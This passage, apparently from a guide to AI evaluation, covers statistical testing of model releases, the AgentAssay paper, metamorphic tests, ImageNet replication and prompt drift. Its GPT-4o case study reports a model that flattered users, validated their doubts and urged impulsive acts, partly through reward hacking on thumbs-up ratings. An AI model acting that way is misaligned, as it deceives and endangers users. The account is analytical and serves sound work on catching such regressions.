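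Repeated runs reduce the remaining noise. In an example from Miller, a team compares two versions on 198 tasks. Running each version ten times per task instead of once lowers the smallest difference the team can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise unless users will get the system at that setting, because the test would otherwise measure a different system from the one they use. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its success rates at the normal temperature are spread evenly between one third and 1, for an average of 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its more probable answer, so it always gets a question right if its success rate was above one half and always gets it wrong if the rate was below. Its average rises to 75%.

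### Related tasks

The 680 runs in the example must be independent. Ten paraphrases of each of 68 requests would not be enough, because a version that misunderstands one request may fail all ten paraphrases. Miller's correction for related questions also works for comparing two versions. The team averages the change in score over each group of related tasks and treats each group as one independent observation.

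*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar remedy, resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

A null test checks the comparison method. The tester takes two samples from the same model and compares them as if they came from different versions. If the method often reports a change, it has a fault, perhaps in its error calculation or its grader, and the team should fix it before testing a real update.

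### Fifty tests at once

A regression suite with a separate verdict for each task needs stricter limits on false alarms. If a team runs 50 independent tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If a single failed test blocked a release, the team would block almost every harmless update. Engineers would soon ignore the failures or rerun the tests until they passed.

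Holm's correction limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Each of the 50 comparisons gives a p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/50, or 0.1%, the next with 5%/49, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which may suit a team that will investigate each one before acting. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, so a user cannot correct for only the few that look interesting.

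Stricter tests need more runs. At the 0.1% significance level, detecting a drop in success rate from 90% to 85% on one task takes about 1,490 runs of each version instead of 680. With 50 tasks, that is almost 150,000 runs in total. Most teams would do better to block releases based on the overall success rate and a few important slices, and use single-task results to find out what went wrong.

### Stopping a test early

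A team might try to save money by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once a difference is significant. With an ordinary test, this produces too many false alarms, because each check is another chance for random variation to look significant. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level give a false alarm about 14% of the time.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every run. Suppose a system should succeed 90% of the time, and the team wants to detect a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. The test keeps a running score:

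1. The score starts at zero.
2. A failure is twice as likely at a success rate of 80% as at 90%, so each failure adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69. Each success adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.12.
3. If the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, the team stops and records a fail.
4. If the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, the team stops and records a pass.
5. Between these limits, the team runs the system again.

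Five straight failures are enough for a fail, and 20 straight successes for a pass. A single failure cancels about six successes. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. The test is slowest when the true rate is around 85%, averaging about 80 runs and sometimes taking far more. Teams therefore usually set a maximum number of runs and record an inconclusive verdict if they reach it.

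Wald's calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of success. If a team works through its easy tasks first, the score may reach the pass limit before the system has attempted a hard one. Choosing a task at random for each run avoids this.

### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines many of these methods in free software for testing agents. Its release gate deploys a version that passes, blocks one that fails, and sends inconclusive cases to a person. For automatic deployment, the tests must also cover enough of the agent's tools and possible paths.

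Cost is the main motivation. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. At 100 runs for each of 50 test scenarios, one regression check would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

The experiments covered five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three kinds of work: online shopping, customer support and programming. The 7,605 trials cost only $227 because the tasks were much smaller than in that estimate. The average trial used between 106 and 561 tokens, depending on the model. According to the paper, sequential testing needed 22 trials where a fixed-length test used 100.

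That saving is close to the best case. The agents succeeded in every trial, so the score fell by the same amount each time and every sequential test stopped after 22 trials. An agent that sometimes fails needs more trials, and Wald's formulas suggest a saving nearer to half. Bhardwaj also did not introduce any regressions, so the experiment could not show whether the shorter test would catch one. He plans to add experiments with regressions in a later version.

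The comparison with 100 trials is also generous, because 100 is roughly the number needed to test one version against a fixed threshold, such as "at least 90%". When the old success rate is itself an estimate, the team must allow for sampling error in both versions. By the paper's formula for comparing two versions, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 215 runs of each, with a one-sided 5% test and 90% power.

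Another problem is that the rule for comparing versions reports a regression only if the difference is statistically significant and the observed fall is at least as large as the smallest fall the team wants to detect. If that minimum is ten points and the true fall is exactly ten, the observed fall will be below ten about half the time. The rule will therefore miss about half of these regressions, although the paper claims that it detects at least 90%. A team can avoid this by setting the minimum well below the fall it needs to catch.

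AgentAssay also tests for changes in how an agent works. It reduces each execution trace, the record of an agent's steps, to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers for properties such as tool use, length, errors and cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two groups of runs. This can detect changes that don't affect the success rate, such as when an agent still finishes every task but takes twice as many steps.

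Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints had 86% power to detect behavioural changes, while pass-or-fail tests had none. Every trial succeeded, so the pass-or-fail tests had no drop in the success rate to detect. The 86% is hard to interpret because the paper does not identify what had changed in the agents' behaviour. If nothing had changed, 86% would be the false-alarm rate. Even a real change in the fingerprint can be an improvement, such as a shorter route to the same result.

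The largest saving the paper claims, 100% of the cost, comes from analysing recorded runs instead of making new ones. Old recordings can show which tools an agent used or whether it broke a rule. But they contain no runs of a new version, so they cannot show whether the new version is worse. The paper acknowledges that regression tests need live runs. Reusing the old version's recordings can save up to half the runs in a comparison if the tasks and the grader are unchanged.

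Bhardwaj is the paper's only author and tested his own software. Wald's method and the three verdicts do not depend on his results, but the claimed savings still need to be tested on known regressions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) has a similar limitation. It studies how well smaller question sets reproduce the full scores and rankings of a company's changing agent, and acknowledges that this does not directly measure whether a release gate would catch a regression.

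### Tests without a right answer

All these comparisons need a grader, but for some tasks the right answer is unknown or impractical to work out. A metamorphic test instead checks a stated relation between the outputs for related inputs. For example, the facts in an assistant's summary of five documents should not depend on the order of the documents. A tester can shuffle the documents and compare the new summary with the original without knowing what a perfect summary would contain.

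Bhardwaj lists several relations that suit agents. Reordering an agent's list of tools should not change the result of a task with a clear solution. Formatting code a second time should not change it. If a request sets a 100-word limit, the answer should stay within it however the user phrases the rest.

With a stochastic system, one broken relation proves little. If a filter labels a comment toxic in 90% of runs, two runs on that same comment will disagree 18% of the time. If a tester changes only the commenter's name and the label changes in 18% of pairs, the tester has no evidence that the name matters. A rate of 30% would be evidence that it does, given enough pairs. The tester therefore needs a control group of repeated, unchanged inputs.

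The same rates can serve as a regression test. If changing the name changes the old version's label in 18% of pairs and the new version's in 30%, the team has found a possible regression without labelling any comments. Detecting a difference of this size takes about 200 pairs for each version, which is about the number of runs needed to compare success rates of 82% and 70%.

A metamorphic relation may be wrong for some inputs. For example, shuffling five news reports can hide which one is the latest, so a good summary might change. Metamorphic tests also miss consistent errors. A filter that labels every comment harmless will pass a test that checks whether changing a name in a comment changes the label. A team can catch that fault by adding a few clearly toxic comments.

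## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version had done well in most of the company's tests, but it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review in unusual detail. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title, likened the account to a good postmortem of a service outage.

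OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Complaints began almost at once. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found more worrying behaviour, with the model validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

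By Sunday the company had decided the update was a failure. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

### Four stages of review

| Stage | What it covered | Result for the April update |
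|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to staff who knew OpenAI's rules for its behaviour | Slightly off, according to some testers |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
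| A/B test | Reactions of a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI describes only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It also tested for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used those tests mainly to track progress.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the update was one of many candidates. OpenAI picked the few that scored best for intelligence and safety and tested them on users. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

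### Changes that looked harmless one at a time

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, each response gets a score from several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

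The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers can illustrate how this might happen. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan, and the main signal scores a frank answer 2.5 points higher than a flattering one. Each of three changes shifts the total by one point towards flattery. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 1.5 points, so an engineer who tested each change alone would have found a frank model every time. With any two, the frank answer leads by 0.5. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.5, and training encourages it.

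Testing every combination of changes is impractical. Ten changes have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and each would need its own training run. A team can instead test all the changes together, as OpenAI did when it put the finished candidate through the whole review. OpenAI could have caught the interaction if that review had measured sycophancy. It could then have looked for the cause by removing one change at a time, as Anthropic later did with Claude Code's instructions, although retraining a model takes far more time and compute than deleting a line of text.

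There is little evidence for OpenAI's explanation. The company called it an early assessment and published no comparison of models with and without each change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. If the ratings signal alone was enough to cause the problem, testing that change separately could have revealed it, again provided that the test measured sycophancy.

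### No test for sycophancy

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company's researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astonished that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, because its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

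The rule existed before the update, so test-first development would have suited it, perhaps with a metamorphic test. For example, a tester could submit the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise. If the gap across many plans was larger for the new model version than for the old one, the team would have found a regression.

### What the A/B test measured

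In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the product. The users also send their own requests, which avoids the unrealistic mix of inputs in many offline evaluations. But the company still has to choose a measure of quality.

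OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. People often like being told they are right, so a model can score better on all of these measures by becoming more sycophantic.

Collecting more ratings would not have helped OpenAI detect the flattery, because a thumbs-up does not record why a user liked a response. Suppose flattery raises the share of thumbs-up ratings from 70% to 72%. With 1,000 ratings for each version, the 95% interval for the rise is about −2 to 6 percentage points, so the result is inconclusive. With 100,000 ratings for each, the interval is 1.6 to 2.4 points. OpenAI would then have had much stronger evidence that users preferred the new version, and so a stronger reason to release it.

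The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because OpenAI had used the same kind of feedback in training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should earn more of them whether or not its answers are better. Choosing the most popular of several candidates added to the problem, since that candidate may have been the one that flattered users most.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the incident, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer test might have helped a little, since users who enjoy praise on the first day may be tired of it by the tenth. But if the test measured success by return visits, a user who came back every day because the model encouraged a delusion would still count as a success.

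The A/B result may have been right despite the public complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, and a quieter majority may have liked the new version. But even an accurate measure of popularity was a poor guide to quality.

### A warning that could not stop the release

OpenAI considered holding back the update because the expert testers were uneasy about it. It went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the experts on the basis of the evaluations and A/B tests.

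The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone created a group chat to discuss sycophancy in HH. The team found the model too eager to prolong conversations and validate users with over-the-top language. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a fairly specific objection.

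Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, is more sympathetic to the decision. It points out that odd models are common during development, that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. It estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of other signals to check before a release. But none of OpenAI's release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, so good scores on them gave little reason to think the testers were wrong.

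A release gate can require a pause when a tester raises a warning. Giving every tester a veto would block too many good versions, just as a regression suite does when any failed test can stop a release. During the pause, the testers collect the conversations that bothered them, the team turns these into a small evaluation, and someone who does not know which version is which compares the old answers with the new. The complaint about over-the-top validation was specific enough to check this way.

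### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said that it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process
- give more weight to spot checks
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release and comment on it directly
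- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model in August 2025, reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model and 0.040 for its reasoning model, where lower is better. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. An A/B test that measured sycophancy this way could have produced evidence against the April update.

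The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI also rewarded the model in training based on a sycophancy score. If similar graders produced the training scores and the test results, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery those graders detect. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, warns that such training could make sycophancy harder for users to notice, though it accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term.

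Later reports contain less about sycophancy itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) cover related harms but give no score for sycophancy, though the company may still measure it internally. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the company had added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts for that work.

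These tests found possible regressions in several later models, including two described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026):

| Model and release date | Offline evaluations | A/B tests or other online experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Slightly worse on emotional reliance | Also worse, with low confidence |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Worse on self-harm | No increase in bad responses on self-harm |
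| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Worse on emotional reliance, but not significantly | No increase |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Significantly worse on self-harm | No increase |

OpenAI released all four. Its offline evaluations use deliberately difficult conversations, so a worse score does not necessarily mean more harm in ordinary use. But the online results are weak reassurance, because bad responses are rare and A/B tests are small. If one reply in 10,000 is bad and each version produces 50,000 replies, the old version would give about five bad replies and a version twice as bad would give about ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the GPT-5.1 report, OpenAI acknowledged the wide error bars and said it keeps measuring after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, also includes forecasts of disallowed content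 based on real conversations.

OpenAI has been more open about small updates. The August 2026 change to ChatGPT had its own safety report, and OpenAI conceded in *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". It is harder to tell whether the new release gate works. System cards describe models that OpenAI released, so they are unlikely to show whether it has blocked one because of its personality.

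### Was the quick rollback enough?

OpenAI argues that evaluations cannot catch everything and that real-world use helps reveal subtle problems. The company recognized the problem with this update two days after completing the rollout, and the full rollback took about another day. By comparison, Anthropic took a month to correct the routing fault in its servers in 2025.

The update had reached all of ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, before OpenAI recognized the problem. Rolling it back could not undo decisions that people had already acted on. OpenAI did not say how many people used the new version. If one in five users did, that would be 100 million people, and if the model's encouragement led one in 100,000 of them to make a serious mistake, that would be 1,000 people.

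Releasing the update to 1% of users first would have cut exposure to about a hundredth, but a gradual release helps only if the company also looks for problems that its usual metrics miss, for example by reading what users write about the new version. The A/B test was already a small release, and OpenAI missed the problem then because it relied on aggregate ratings and usage.

The rollback restored a version that was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to an update from late March, known as GG, to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. A regression test that compared the April update, HH, only with GG would have understated the problem, so a release test for sycophancy also needs a fixed limit.

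OpenAI was much slower to recognize harm that users did not complain about. In March, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had, but the company was not then searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The newspaper did not link these cases to HH in particular, and a list of cases cannot show how often the chatbot caused a crisis. GG remained the default after the rollback, and OpenAI did not introduce a less validating default, GPT-5, until August.

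## New test sets for old benchmarks, and user prompts that change over time

OpenAI ran its offline evaluations of GPT-4o on fixed datasets. This is common because a team can compare two versions directly only if both attempt the same tasks. But developers may gradually tune a system to those tasks, as can happen with coding benchmarks, and users may start asking for things the tasks don't cover. A 2019 experiment looked for signs of such tuning in image classifiers, programs that name the main object in a picture.

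### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, such as goldfish and thrones. By 2019, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same ImageNet test pictures for almost ten years. If they had kept design changes that happened to suit those pictures, the published accuracies would be too high. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could:

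1. They searched the photo site Flickr, ImageNet's source, for pictures that people had uploaded in about the same period as the originals.
2. They showed online workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select those that contained a given object. At least ten workers saw each picture. The share who selected it is its selection frequency.
3. They mixed some original ImageNet pictures into the grids to measure their selection frequencies too.
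4. For each category, they sampled ten new pictures with about the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals, and removed any with wrong labels.

Every model did worse on the resulting 10,000 pictures. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Sampling error on a test set this size is at most about one point either way, so chance doesn't explain the fall. Either researchers had tuned their models to the old pictures, or the new pictures were harder.

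The ranking of the models is evidence against tuning. A simple formula fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

By this formula, a model with 70% on the old set gets 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% gets 68.6%, so a lead of 10 points grows to 11.1. Later models had more opportunity to benefit from tuning, so if tuning had produced their gains, their lead should have shrunk on pictures that nobody had tuned to. Instead, leads grew and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern, with an even steeper slope of 1.69, on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark that more researchers had the resources to tune on.

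The size of the old test set may help explain why tuning did so little damage. In the earlier example of a team that tried 20 prompts on 100 tasks, the top prompt's score was about eight points too high. ImageNet researchers usually tested on 50,000 pictures. If 20 models all had a true accuracy of 80%, the highest score on a test that size would typically be only about 0.3 points too high.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not rule out every kind of overfitting. If years of tuning had raised every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would be the same. To test for this, they would have needed images randomly held out from the original ImageNet collection, and they knew of none.

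They thought it more likely that the new pictures were harder, and they showed how easily this can happen by choosing pictures from the same Flickr candidates in three ways:

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Require a selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
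| Take the ten most often selected in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The labels were correct in all three sets, but average accuracy was 14 points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest. A benchmark score therefore depends heavily on details of data collection that few of its users read about.

### A bias in the selection of pictures

The new pictures in the first row of the table should have been slightly easier than the originals, because the originals had a lower average selection frequency (71%) in the same experiment. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the discrepancy to the small number of workers who saw each picture.

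Suppose that 90% of all workers would select a clear picture and 50% would select an unclear one. A picture that seven out of ten workers select could be either kind. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their pictures for clarity, so perhaps 90% of them are clear. An ImageNet picture with seven votes then has an 82% chance of being clear. If only half of the unfiltered Flickr candidates are clear, a Flickr picture with seven votes has a 33% chance. Matching pictures by votes will therefore replace many clear pictures with unclear ones that got more votes than expected by chance.

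Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again, with 40 workers per picture. The average was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder after all. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because the group screened its workers more strictly. To check that the stricter screening had not created the difference, they also repeated the matching on the 2019 data with five workers per picture instead of ten. The average fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noisy votes were the cause.

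They then estimated how the models would have done on new pictures with the same selection frequencies as the old ones. Simple reweighting with the new measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 votes give a slightly noisy measure, and correcting for that noise reduced the drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

The correction supports Recht and colleagues' view that the new pictures were harder, and explains why. It cannot identify what caused the remaining 3.6 points, which could come from tuning that helped all the models equally or from some other difference between the two sets of pictures.

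Natural differences like these are hard to imitate in a laboratory. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Models that were more robust to artificial changes, such as added noise or simulated weather, were often no more robust to natural ones. The Princeton study's reworded requests and injected faults are also artificial, so an agent's scores on them may be a poor guide to how it will handle new users.

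### Importance weighting

Engstrom and colleagues' reweighting is an example of importance weighting, the general form of the earlier correction for a changed mix of routine and unusual inputs. Each test result gets a weight:

weight = share of this kind of input in use / share of this kind of input in the test

Suppose a bank tests an assistant on 1,000 requests, and the mix in use is different:

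| Kind of request | Share of test | Share of use | Weight | Tasks in test | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account balance | 50% | 30% | 0.6 | 500 | 10 |
| Disputed payment | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 400 | 20 |
| Suspected fraud | 10% | 40% | 4 | 100 | 20 |

The test has 50 failures, for a failure rate of 5%. To estimate the rate in use, the bank adds up the weights of the failed tasks and divides by 1,000:

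(10 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.75 + 20 × 4) / 1,000 = 10.1%

The estimate has a standard error of 1.6 points because it depends mostly on 100 fraud reports that each count four times. With 1,000 requests in the new proportions, the standard error would be about 1.0 points.

When inputs do not fall into obvious kinds, a team can train a program to distinguish test inputs from inputs from actual use, using equal numbers of each. If the program gives a test input an 80% chance of coming from actual use, inputs like it are about four times as common in use as in the test, so the team gives it a weight of 4.

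Importance weighting fails when the test has no examples of a kind of input. Suppose 10% of the bank's customers begin to send photographs of letters, and the test contains no photographs. Their weight would be 10% divided by zero. If the failure rate on all other requests is 10.1%, the overall rate could be anything from 9.1%, if the assistant handles every photograph correctly, to 19.1%, if it handles none correctly.

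*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early case from a handwriting-recognition competition. The training data came from US Census workers, while the official test used handwriting from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on the workers' handwriting did much worse on the students'. A developer who had only the workers' samples could not have predicted this by reweighting them, unless some of the workers' handwriting resembled the students'.

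Hidden differences in difficulty among inputs of the same kind, such as the pictures with seven votes, also bias the estimate. Hospitals face this problem when they use a diagnostic program on patients from a different population.

Reweighting also fails when the right answers have changed. In one dataset used by Thomas and colleagues, the task is to give the subject code of papers on the preprint site arXiv. The site has since revised its codes, so some economics papers labeled "q-fin.EC" in the dataset now have the code "econ.GN". A grader with the old answer key would reject the current code, and giving economics papers more weight would increase the effect of this error on the score. Thomas and colleagues kept the old codes and gave every model a list of the permitted answers. This keeps scores comparable over time, but the test now measures how well a model can use an outdated classification.

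Each question about the news began with the date, following the dataset's own practice. A question about who leads a country then has one right answer for each date, so the answer key stays correct. This works only if users' questions also include a date or the product adds one.

### How much do users' prompts change?

Recht and colleagues could rebuild ImageNet because its makers had documented how they collected it. Requests to a chatbot follow no such procedure, so a developer has to look at real requests to find out how they change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses WildChat for this, a collection of about a million requests from people who shared their conversations in return for free access to OpenAI's models.

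The requests date from April 2023 to May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum took about 479,000 opening prompts in English and divided them in three ways: into 12 consecutive periods, which they call months; into eight groups of users; and into nine regions, such as California, Paris and Tokyo. They grouped users by how early each person first appeared in the data and how many prompts that person sent per day. They created 192 settings, each pairing one set of prompts for training with another for testing.

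The main measure of shift was a score called MAUVE. The method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content, sorts the prompts into clusters, and compares what share of each set falls into each cluster. A score near 1 means the two sets are very similar, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other.

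To measure the effect on quality, Seegmiller and Preum took three small open models, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and trained each on 27 different sets of prompts, along with the replies that OpenAI's models had given. This produced 81 models. In each setting, a model trained on the "wrong" prompts competed with a reference model trained on prompts from the same period, group or region as the test. GPT-4o judged which gave the better answer. With 100 test prompts per setting and three base models, this made 57,600 comparisons:

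| Difference between training and test prompts | Settings | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost to the reference model | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss of 73% in the paper's summary is the average of the three percentages of lost comparisons, not a fall in accuracy. A model can lose a comparison even when its answer is only slightly worse, so the figure does not measure how many answers were unacceptable.

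MAUVE did not predict well how often a model would lose. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different months, but models lost twice as many comparisons across user groups. This is partly due to the study's design. The reference model for month 11 trained on a sample from all 12 months so far, and a competitor whose data stopped at month 8 had trained on data from nine of them. The two models therefore had much more in common than models trained on separate user groups.

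The results for user groups and regions are also surprisingly lopsided. Both models in each comparison started from the same base model and were trained on the same number of prompts, and many of the requests were open-ended, such as writing a story. One would expect the model trained on the wrong prompts to win more than 1 or 2% of the time by luck. A possible explanation is that some test prompts closely resembled the reference model's training prompts. Seegmiller and Preum kept the two sets separate, but they noticed that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. Comparing two models trained on separate samples from the same group would be a useful check. The study reports a baseline of this kind for MAUVE but not for the comparisons.

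Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts that were typical of the differences. A typical early prompt asked for sentences with the word "impartial", while a later one set out detailed rules for writing prompts for an image generator. Later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format. The regional examples include a prompt from Paris in French, so the filter for English was imperfect. Some of the measured difference between regions may therefore be a difference in language.

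### What small models can show about frontier systems

The evidence that prompts change comes from real users, so it is relevant to any chatbot, though people who accept free access in return for their data may not be typical. The results on quality are much harder to apply to frontier models, because the trained models were small and had learned to follow instructions from only 5,000 or 10,000 prompts. A frontier model learns from far more varied examples and has probably seen requests like those of most user groups, so it may lose much less quality when its users change.

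The study shows whether training on the right users' prompts produces a better model than training on the wrong ones, but most developers need to know whether a model they have already released does worse on this month's requests than on last year's. The results are most useful to a company that tunes a small model on its existing customers' requests and then offers it to new customers, because that is roughly what Seegmiller and Preum did.

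Running one finished model on tasks from different years is a more direct test. Thomas and colleagues did this with GPT-5.6 Sol and the related model Luna on two datasets. One has questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020. The other has passages from scientific articles published from 2012 to 2025, and the model must pick which of several papers each passage cites. Both models did better on more recent news but worse on more recent scientific articles. Frontier models are therefore sensitive to the date of a task, but newer tasks are not always harder for them. The citation task may have become harder because recent articles cite more papers, which would give the model more candidates to choose from.

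### Why recent scores predict better

A benchmark usually reports one average over all its tasks, whatever their age. Thomas and colleagues compared this average with other ways of predicting how a model will do on tasks from the next year or month. They used 12 datasets of dated tasks, covering subjects such as medicine, patents, court decisions and software vulnerabilities. They tested 13 open models, six of them also in a reasoning or "thinking" mode, for a total of 19.

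For each year, they calculated a model's score on that year's tasks and predicted it using only scores from earlier years. Predicting the average of all past scores was off by 3.1 percentage points, extending a straight line through them was off by 2.8, and reusing the latest year's score was off by 2.0. Chronos-2, a model built for forecasting, did slightly better at 1.9.

Including old scores can make a forecast worse. Suppose a model's true success rate is one percentage point lower on each new year's tasks. The latest year's score then overestimates next year's by one point, and the average of the last five years overestimates it by three. If the success rate did not change from year to year, the average would be the better forecast, because it uses more tasks and so contains less random error.

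The choice therefore depends on how many tasks a team has. Many of the datasets contain 5,000 or 10,000 tasks per year, so each yearly score has a standard error of well under a point. With only 200 tasks per year and a success rate of about 75%, the standard error is about three points. In the example, the latest score and the five-year average would then be about equally accurate, with a typical error of a little over three points. With fewer tasks, the average would be more accurate.

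Monthly results fit this explanation. The latest month's score had an error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 for the average of all past months, but methods that combine recent months did better still. One of them, simple exponential smoothing, had an error of 1.4. It calculates each forecast as

new forecast = a × latest score + (1 − a) × previous forecast

where a is a number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.3, a score from 12 months earlier has only about 1% as much influence as the latest one. The method smooths out some of the monthly noise while still giving little weight to old tasks.

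The difference was larger on LiveCodeBench, the programming puzzles Zhong and colleagues used in their experiments on cheating. The latest month's score reduced the error by 45%, from 15.5 points to 8.5. Models may do better on old puzzles because they saw the solutions in training, so Thomas and colleagues repeated the analysis using only puzzles published after each model's training data ended. The error still fell by 39%, so remembered solutions can explain only a small part of the reduction.

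Written language also changes over time. Researchers trained small models from scratch, each on web text from a single year, and tested them on text from other years. The models predicted text from nearby years best and did worse on text from later years than on text from earlier ones.

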